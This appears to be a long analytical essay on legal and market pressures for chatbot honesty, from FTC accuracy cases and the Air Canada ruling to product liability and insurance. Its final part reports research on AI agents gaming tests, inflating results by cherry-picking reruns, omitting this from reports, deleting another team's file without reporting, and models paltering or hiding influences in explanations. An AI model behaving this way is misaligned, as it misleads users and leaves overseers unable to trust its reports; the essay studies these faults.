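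A company that makes a factual claim about performance also needs evidence for it before publishing it. An advertiser who guesses that its product is 98% accurate therefore breaks the law even if the guess is right. This is very close to a rule of honesty, and it is stricter than anything the law demands of a chatbot's own answers, such as a guess of forty-one repairs a week.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its output. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC said DoNotPay also claimed it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and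 stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Workado sold a program that it claimed could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC alleged that the program was effective only on academic writing, although Workado had advertised that the model was also developed on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The final order bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and report to the FTC for several years.

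Neither order requires a better model. Workado could retrain its detector on blog posts, but it could also comply by advertising the detector as a tool for academic essays, which would take one new sentence on its website.

Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, a figure the Texas attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. For five years it must either explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor support it, and it must tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

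Supporting a claimed error rate of one in 100,000 would take doctors 25,000 hours. If a checker finds no errors in n summaries, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so doctors would have to check 300,000 summaries, at five minutes each, and find no errors. Supporting a claim of one in 100 would take 300 summaries and 25 hours. A company that wants to stay within the law will therefore tend to claim less accuracy. It can also narrow its definition of "severe", provided it publishes the definition.

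These cases still do some good. In Akerlof's market for used cars, honest sellers fail because buyers can't believe anyone's claims. If regulators punish unsupported figures, a developer that can support a good figure can charge more, which gives it a reason to improve the model. An FTC official made a similar point about Workado, saying that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers.

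But the benefit extends only to measurable qualities. A company needs evidence to advertise a hallucination rate of 2%, but probably not to call its chatbot honest or truth-seeking, because the law treats vague praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to make advertisements more modest or vaguer.

### A chatbot that misstates its owner's terms

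Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and the airline turned down his claim.

Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a false statement made without reasonable care to someone who relies on it. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

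The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct rule. The tribunal still held the airline liable, because it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. A general warning would probably have failed for the same reason. The airline can easily provide a better answer, since it wrote the rule and can have the chatbot quote it. It can just as easily have the chatbot refuse to answer, or remove it. Soon after the ruling, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's site.

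Moffatt discovered the error because Air Canada refused to do what its chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had told him that the airline offered no bereavement fares, he would have paid full price and might never have learned otherwise. A company that learns about errors from customers' claims will correct overgenerous answers but mostly miss the ones that wrongly deny customers something, and those errors save it money.

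### Warnings about hallucination, and a letter about flattery

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has treated the lack of a proper warning as an unfair practice in itself. In June 2025 it opened proceedings against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for not telling users clearly enough that its chatbot can hallucinate. The chat page carried just a short notice in English that the text was AI-generated and for reference only. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian, and the authority closed the case without a fine around the end of the year. It has also brought proceedings against other chatbot companies over the same issue.

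The Italian authority can act before anyone suffers a loss, and an official can check for the warning by opening the website, so the chance of detecting a missing warning is close to 100%. DeepSeek can add one for the cost of a translation, but like the standing warning that helped OpenAI in Georgia, it doesn't tell users which answers are invented.

In December 2025, more than forty US state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from chatbots that encouraged users' delusions or self-harm. They warned that such outputs might violate state law. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, public incident reports, notices to users exposed to harmful outputs, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions.

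This letter is one of the few official demands that treat flattery as a fault, and a company couldn't meet it by adding a warning. Independent audits could detect flattery, but the letter has no legal force, and an attorney general who wanted to impose audits would have to sue or negotiate a settlement. Until then, the cheapest response is a polite reply, though a company that keeps ignoring the problem will find it harder to plead ignorance in a later lawsuit.

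### Whether any law requires an AI to tell the truth

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched EU law for such a duty. They worry about what they call careless speech, meaning subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers that a chatbot presents in a confident tone. Few of these errors are worth suing over, but they fear that together the errors will gradually damage science, education and public debate. They found that duties to be truthful exist only for particular speakers and settings, such as public bodies and some professions, and that none covers a general chatbot.

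"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes creating such a duty, which would require developers to reduce careless speech and would leave an open public process, rather than the companies, to decide what counts as true. Careless speech includes more than false statements. It would plausibly cover a reply that listed three encouraging facts about a shop and left the user misled, and it comes close to covering a lucky guess, because the fault lies partly in the unearned confidence. Much would depend on how a regulator tested for it. If the regulator looked for cautious wording, developers could pass by adding "this may be inaccurate" to everything.

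Existing rules ask for considerably less:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet fully in force) | Mainly makers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, stated in the instructions | State a modest figure and meet it |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation (since February 2025) | Anyone who sells or uses AI in the EU | No deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Avoid the most extreme designs |
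| Chinese measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Companies that offer chatbots to the public | Effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability | Accepted techniques and a warning; refusal on sensitive subjects |
| US federal purchasing rules (since December 2025) | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Truthful answers to factual questions and admission of uncertainty | Documentation |

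Under the EU rules, a bank that used AI to assess the shop owner's creditworthiness would need a suitably accurate system, but this requirement doesn't apply to the chatbot that assessed her business plan. The chatbot's developer has to document the model, and people must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The ban on manipulation is the Act's closest provision to a rule of honesty, since a technique can deceive without any false statement. But ordinary flattery about a business plan is unlikely to meet the ban's conditions, and somebody would have to prove that the flattery caused significant harm.

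In draft rules from April 2023, China's regulators said that generated content should be true and accurate. The final rules, published three months later, only require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, presumably because nobody could have met the original standard.

The American purchasing rules come from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and guidance that the White House budget office issued that December. Under them, a language model sold to the government should be truthful when asked for facts and should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Very few legal texts require anything so close to calibration. But the guidance mostly has agencies ask the seller for items such as a usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad output. A company can provide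 all of these without changing how often its model presents guesses as facts. An agency could also test the model before buying it, and the government is a large enough customer for such tests to matter to sellers.

### Secret steering as deception

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would apply the ordinary test for deception to the output of AI systems. Its premise, which the State Attorneys General (2026) quote in their comment, is that AI companies have told people, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output. Consumers rely on this. According to the agency's summary, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), a company may therefore be deceiving consumers if it steers its system against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law.

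Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the FTC's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned what companies claimed their products could do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's note, explains that the proposal extends the concept of deception to how a company designs and optimises its model.

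The theory could reach well beyond state laws. A developer that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up clicks is also steering it, and most users would be surprised to learn that the chatbot praised their business plan partly because other people like being praised. If the FTC pursued such cases, American law would have something like a rule against sycophancy.

Under the proposal, a company can also avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing its model's aims truthfully. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* adds that the disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and repeated. That is more demanding than a line in the terms of use, but a notice saying "we also train our assistant to be encouraging" would still cost much less than retraining the model. The notice might also help users if it led them to discount the encouragement.

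The FTC's main target is state law. Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that an executive order told the agency to say when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In its announcement, the FTC accuses Colorado's AI Act of coercing companies into serving the state's ideological objectives. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replies that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying a state law. The attorneys general share the FTC's view that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly and value accurate output. Public comment closed on 31 July, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

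### Free speech and official truth

American courts let the government punish false advertising because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. They give much more protection to other false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to remove protection. A general legal duty to make chatbots truthful would be open to challenge under that decision.

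The government could more easily defend rules on a chatbot's answers if those answers weren't speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court took up the question. In its comment on the FTC proposal, the ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models involve speech or editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, and others don't. That seems right, so a duty limited to, say, a bank's statements about its own fees is much safer constitutionally than one that covers answers about history.

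The other objection is that a duty to tell the truth gives someone the power to decide what is true. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth". They have good reason to worry. The Chinese measures that call for accuracy also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the safest way to satisfy both is to refuse to discuss politically sensitive history. In the United States, the order that requires truthful models begins with a complaint about one side's politics, and a later administration could use the same wording against the other side.

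Evans and colleagues would limit penalties to plainly false claims, and Wachter and colleagues would involve the public. Both proposals reduce the danger without removing it. Rules about honesty may be somewhat safer than rules about truth. An official doesn't need to judge a plan to test whether a chatbot praises it more when the user wrote it. But officials would still choose the questions, and could choose only those that embarrass companies they dislike.

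Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that governments shouldn't write special rules for AI, because legislatures can't predict where a technology is going and large companies tend to capture the rules meant to restrain them. The ordinary law of fraud, contract and negligence has coped with new technology since the printing press, and judges can adapt it case by case. This argument is strong for harms that bring somebody to court, but much weaker for careless speech, where each victim loses too little to sue or never learns of the harm.

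### From mushroom guides to chatbots

Misled users aren't guaranteed a legal remedy, even for a serious injury. Two Americans picked wild mushrooms using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate them and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming that the book's information about a deadly species was misleading, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, but the court held that this rule covers only physical things, such as a book's paper and binding. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts, because such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas.

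The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products in lawsuits over crashes. It reasoned that a chart is a tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use such a tool. It added that software might also count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

A chatbot's advice on mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia's, but software generates it. The publisher in *Winter* won partly because someone else had written the book. A chatbot has no separate author for the injured person to sue, so the case for sparing the developer is weaker. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found many obstacles to holding developers liable under existing law. They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider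 which designs their rulings would encourage. For example, a ruling that protected only verbatim quotation would push developers towards chatbots that quote without explaining.

### The pastor's lawsuit

American courts may soon have to decide whether the rule for books covers chatbots. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), gives only his side, and OpenAI may dispute much of it. According to the complaint, Winters had spent years looking for an explanation of his health problems before he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about them. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, the chatbot advised him to consult a healthcare provider. It allegedly gave such advice less often as the conversations grew longer, and it diagnosed a nervous system disorder and drew up a recovery plan.

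By summer 2025 Winters was having dizzy spells. The chatbot allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and not to treat the spells as serious until he had eight to ten more. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it said this was very likely a minor part of his existing condition and "not something dangerous". It also appealed to his faith, telling him that God had not designed his body to endlessly fail. Hours later he nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. His doctors reportedly thought his immobility was the likely cause.

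The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes Winters's suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. No court appears to have ruled on its claims yet. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers an earlier suit over health information, brought by the family of a man who died after asking ChatGPT about drugs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a newer suit, in which parents blame ChatGPT for designing the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication.

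His lawyers wrote the complaint with the book cases in mind. Besides alleging that the medical information was false, they call ChatGPT a defectively designed product and list among its defects sycophancy, a humanlike manner, and a memory that let it use his beliefs in its replies. A court could accept this without holding that a false sentence is a defective product. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims on a similar basis, where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

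If this approach succeeds, product liability will discourage flattery more directly than defamation law or court sanctions do. Saved conversations would also be good evidence. An expert could describe the same symptoms to the same model as a neutral user would, and see whether it recommended going to a hospital.

Winters's claims against OpenAI would lead a developer to make different changes. He argues that OpenAI failed to warn him, because the notice under the chat said only that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If he won on that claim alone, the cheapest response would be a larger and more specific warning. His design claims call for "hard stops" in conversations about medical care, which would require ChatGPT to refuse.

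According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its usage policies in October 2025 to prohibit using its products for personalised medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. The new wording makes a user who follows such advice look partly at fault, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from giving it. Three months later the company launched ChatGPT Health, which it describes as supporting medical care, not replacing it. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI, commenting on the lawsuit, also said its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

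A better answer would have been to recognise that dizziness, immobility and a painful groin can indicate a blood clot, and to send him to hospital. That is hard to do reliably. The complaint cites a study that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by doctors, each under 16 conditions, and found that it missed more than half of the emergencies.

Liability alone would not necessarily lead to better answers, because developers would pay for only some of their chatbots' mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people describe worrying symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. A careful chatbot recognises 90 of the emergencies and sends 500 other people to hospital unnecessarily. A second chatbot tells everyone to see a doctor at once. If each missed emergency costs the developer €100,000 in claims on average, the careful chatbot costs it €1 million and the second costs it nothing. But the second sends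 9,900 people to hospital unnecessarily. At €100 a visit, they or their health insurers pay €990,000, and none of them will sue. In practice, many people would learn to ignore advice that everybody gets, including some of the 100 who need it.

### Fault in China, defects in Europe

A court in Hangzhou ruled for the developer in what Chinese media described as the country's first case over an AI hallucination. A user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a college and received wrong information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

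The court dismissed Liang's case in a ruling that became widely known in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that a chatbot cannot make promises on its developer's behalf and that the service was not a product, so Liang had to prove the developer was at fault. The developer had displayed warnings and used accepted techniques to improve accuracy, such as looking up information before answering. Liang also hadn't shown any loss. Air Canada lost on what looks like the same point, but its chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which the airline knew and the customer couldn't be expected to doubt.

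Under the Hangzhou approach, a developer avoids liability if it warns users and does roughly what its competitors do. This gives companies a reason to keep up with the industry but not to move ahead of it. As in the Georgia defamation case, the court examined the developer's general efforts, not whether it could have prevented this particular falsehood. The model also expressed unfounded confidence by insisting it was right and offering money to prove it, but the court treated this as legally irrelevant.

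The European Union is moving in the other direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In the four-factor comparison, these changes raise the chance of attribution, and attribution had been one of the main obstacles to suing a developer.

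It is less clear whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, like the American judges in the mushroom case, that inaccurate advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive likewise states that information is not a product. A developer will argue that its chatbot's answers are information. Someone in Winters's position will reply that the answers are what the software does, and that software which sends a sick person to a recliner is unsafe. National courts will have to choose, and the EU's highest court may not settle the matter for years.

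Warnings will help developers less in Europe than in Hangzhou. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, and a company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use. If courts accept that dangerous advice can be a defect, developers will often find it cheapest to refuse health questions or refer users to a doctor. Improving the answers becomes worthwhile when the service earns enough to pay for the work, as a specialised health product might.

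The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the shop owner's business losses. To recover those, she would need a claim in contract or negligence, where she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and that better advice would have changed what happened to the shop.

### What insurers add

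If a company insures itself against lawsuits, the effect of liability depends on the insurance. Many American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure somebody or damage property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly interested in three standard clauses that exclude AI. The law firm Fenwick describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal adds that it won't be clear how many insurers will use such clauses until policies come up for renewal. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* (2026).

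One might expect a company without insurance to be more careful, since it pays for its own mistakes. That holds only for companies that can afford to pay. Suppose a start-up with assets of €500,000 offers a health chatbot that has a 1% chance each year of causing an injury worth €5 million. The expected harm is €50,000 a year, and the start-up can halve the risk by improving its answers. What it gains from doing so depends on its insurance:

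| Insurance | Cost of the risk to the start-up per year | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover at a fixed premium | €50,000 | €0 |
| AI excluded | €5,000, since it can lose only its assets | €2,500 |
| Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | €50,000 | €25,000 |

The exclusion gives the start-up only a tenth of the incentive it should have, and leaves an injured user with a claim against a bankrupt company. A larger business has more to lose, and its cheapest response to an exclusion may be to withdraw the chatbot from customers or limit it to approved answers. Only the premium that varies with the risk fully rewards better answers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for a similar approach, in which insurers would make sound risk management a condition of full cover, as they have done with cybersecurity. It concedes that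 insurers still struggle to quantify AI risk.

An insurer pricing the risk will naturally rely on what it can measure. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from Armilla, a start-up that tests a customer's AI model before covering it. The policy pays out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the tests, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This gives everyone involved a financial interest in measured accuracy. But a chatbot that had always flattered its users would score the same in the earlier and later tests, and the insurer would have no reason to charge more for it unless those users began to sue.

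## Dishonesty that no pressure catches

Insurers, benchmarks, customers, newspapers and courts all miss some faults, but often different ones, so a fault that one misses may still hurt the company through another. Nearly all of them miss six kinds of dishonesty, because these contain no false sentence to check or give nobody a reason to complain.

### Omission and selective emphasis

A system misleads by omission when everything it states is true but it leaves out or plays down a fact it knows that would change a reasonable reader's decision. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this paltering. Its example is an assistant that tells an investor about a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.

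Researchers measured paltering in a simulated shop, where the assistant could see a table of each product's features but the customer could see only the price. They compared small language models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of answers got a perfect satisfaction rating, and paltering had risen by 57.8%.

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each habit harmed customers who acted on the advice. Before training, paltering lowered the value of a customer's choice by 0.49 on the study's scale, about as much as an unsupported claim did (0.58). After training, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and an unsupported claim by 0.53. Paltering had become the more harmful of the two, although a fact-checker would flag only the unsupported claims, because paltering misleads with true statements.

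The models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, are old and very small, and in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios paltering rose by only 7.9%. The labels are also open to dispute. An AI judge assigned them, and it matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a problem for the study and a bigger one for a plaintiff, who would have to persuade a court that an answer was misleading when ordinary readers can't agree on whether it was.

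The EU's right to be forgotten can require a company to leave out true information about a person. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers will comply, but want the system to disclose, wherever the law allows, that a legal requirement affected the answer. Without that disclosure, a user can't tell whether anything was left out, or whether the reason was legal or commercial.

### Confidence without grounds

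A system can also mislead by stating something more firmly, or more vaguely, than its information justifies. Suppose a customer asks whether the cheapest phone supports 5G, and the product table doesn't say. An assistant that answers yes has no grounds for it. Liang and colleagues tested this directly by controlling what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted:

| What the product table said | Assistant said yes before training | Assistant said yes after training |
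|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer who buys a phone after being told, without any basis, that it has 5G will soon find out if it doesn't. But if the claim turns out to be right, nobody has a reason to complain, as with the lucky guess about bicycle repairs.

The trained models might simply have lost track of the facts. To find out, Liang and colleagues devised a measure they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech that is indifferent to the truth:

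index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, and y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. For four statements with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that affirms the first two and denies the others has an index of about 0.01. A model that affirms the first and last has an index of 1, because its claims are unrelated to its probabilities. A consistent liar, which denies the first two and affirms the others, also has an index of about 0.01, because it has to keep track of the truth to contradict it.

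Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than they became confused about it. The probability used here is only one possible estimate of a model's belief, but the result is consistent with the table.

A developer risks less when its model is vague than when it is overconfident. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o-mini used evasive phrases such as "many experts say" in 83% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 36%. Many of those questions have no agreed answer, so some of the vagueness was probably justified. Readers will have trouble proving that the rest was unjustified, because vague statements are rarely false.

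### Explanations that do not match the reasoning

Suppose the bank turns down the bicycle shop owner's loan, and its AI system explains that her business hasn't been trading long enough. In fact, her postcode was the deciding factor. An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. She might wait two years, reapply and get the same result. She might also have a discrimination claim, but she has no reason to suspect it.

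Researchers can study this by planting an influence and checking whether the model admits to it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 498 multiple-choice questions and added misleading hints, for instance that a professor favoured a certain answer or that it came from a leaked source. The test covered 12 openly available models that write out private reasoning before they answer. In 10,506 cases a model followed the hint to a wrong answer:

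| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |

Models left the hint out of their answers in 39% of cases when they had followed the professor, but in 63% when they had followed information they weren't supposed to have. The rate also varied by model. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer 19.6% of the time, and Step-3.5-Flash did so 94.7% of the time. This range suggests that training affects whether models hide the influence, and that hiding it is avoidable. Young hypothesizes that rewards for correct final answers teach models to leave a suspicious-looking influence out of the text that users see.

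The 55.4% figure needs some care because Young searched for keywords, and words like "source" and "pattern" can appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The figure measures silence about the hint, which is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false explanation.

Even the private reasoning may not be a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, its reasoning was 96% as similar as when its conclusions agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. This makes it hard to believe that the reasoning determined the answer, though a measure of overall similarity could miss one decisive sentence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithful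 reasoning in natural settings as well as in tests with planted hints.

### An agent's account of its own work

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own and usually ends with a report. The report is dishonest if it misstates what the agent did or leaves out something the reader needs to judge the result. Because people delegate work to avoid following every step, they depend on the report more than they would on a single answer.

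*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method of training language models that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The better agent achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had obtained with a recent method unknown to the models.

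The agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own.

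Owen and Bye write that the reports weren't directly untrue, but that they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by building on the human method, which it had apparently memorised. Its report didn't mention the method either. It is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a reader could have checked every sentence, found no error, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

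The broadest public measurement of cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

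Cheating and false reporting are different faults, but they often occur together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The person who gave the instruction would see the free space and assume the task had gone well. The other team would notice the missing file, but might blame a colleague or a faulty disk.

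Cheating can also raise the score by which people judge an agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an individual check of every run by 22 models on a set of security tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Earlier audits of such tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, so how much cheating an audit finds may depend heavily on how closely someone reads the logs.

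Catching an agent once may not be enough, either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen others' work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A company that checks only whether the final work passes could therefore end up with a whole team of agents using the same shortcut.

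### What a system says about itself and its maker

Systems can make false or misleading statements about their own abilities, sources and instructions, or about the company that built them. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code on its own laptop, though it had no laptop and no way of running code. That claim is absurd enough for a user to doubt, but statements such as "I don't keep what you tell me" and "I have no instructions about that company" are plausible, and only the company that runs the chatbot can check them.

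Good measurements of this kind of dishonesty are scarce. The closest evidence on loyalty to a maker comes from Liang and colleagues, who told assistants to represent both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini also did more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot asked to compare its maker with a competitor has a similar conflict of interest, although the prompt doesn't state it. It might accurately praise its maker's privacy policy without mentioning that the competitor's is stricter.

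Competitors have a better chance than users of challenging such statements. In the United States a company can sue a rival for false advertising, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot's reply to one person counts as advertising. The competitor would first have to learn what the chatbot tells people. If the reply contains only true statements, the competitor would also have to show that they create a false impression.

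### Slants too small to see

A slant is a consistent lean in the facts, arguments or words a system chooses. One too slight to notice in a single answer can still matter when millions of people receive answers. Suppose ten million voters ask a chatbot about a referendum on rent control, and it puts the supporters' case first in 51% of its answers. If one reader in twenty sides with whichever case comes first, the supporters win 255,000 people and their opponents win 245,000. The supporters gain a net 10,000 votes, although no voter received a false statement or an answer that looked unfair.

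It would take about 10,000 answers to distinguish a lean of 51 to 49 from chance. A voter who asks twice can't detect it, but the developer or a research group could collect that many answers for fairly little money.

Large slants are easier to produce and to measure. When Liang and colleagues added a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to political prompts, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers that contained paltering rose from 0% to 19%. A company that deploys a model can add such a viewpoint to the model's instructions, where users won't see it.

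Developers have also begun to publish measurements. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any sign of political bias. People were sending it about 2.5 billion messages a day, so up to 250,000 answers a day could still have been biased. More importantly, OpenAI graded the answers one at a time, so every answer about the referendum would have passed because each gave both sides.

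### Who notices, who can claim and what moves

| Kind of dishonesty | Who would notice | Who could make a claim | What number would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Someone who already knows the missing fact | A user who can prove that the fact would have changed her decision | User satisfaction may rise; accuracy stays the same |
| Confidence without grounds | A user, but only if the claim proves false | A user who lost money on a false claim | Hallucination rates, on questions with known answers |
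| Unfaithful explanation | A researcher who planted the real influence | Someone refused credit or work, if she learns the real reason | Almost none outside research |
| False report of work | Someone who repeats the work or reads the logs | A client whose contract covers the work | Task success may rise; so may the cheating rate, if somebody tests for it |
| Statements about itself or its maker | The maker, and sometimes a competitor | A competitor or consumer agency, if the statement misleads buyers | Almost none |
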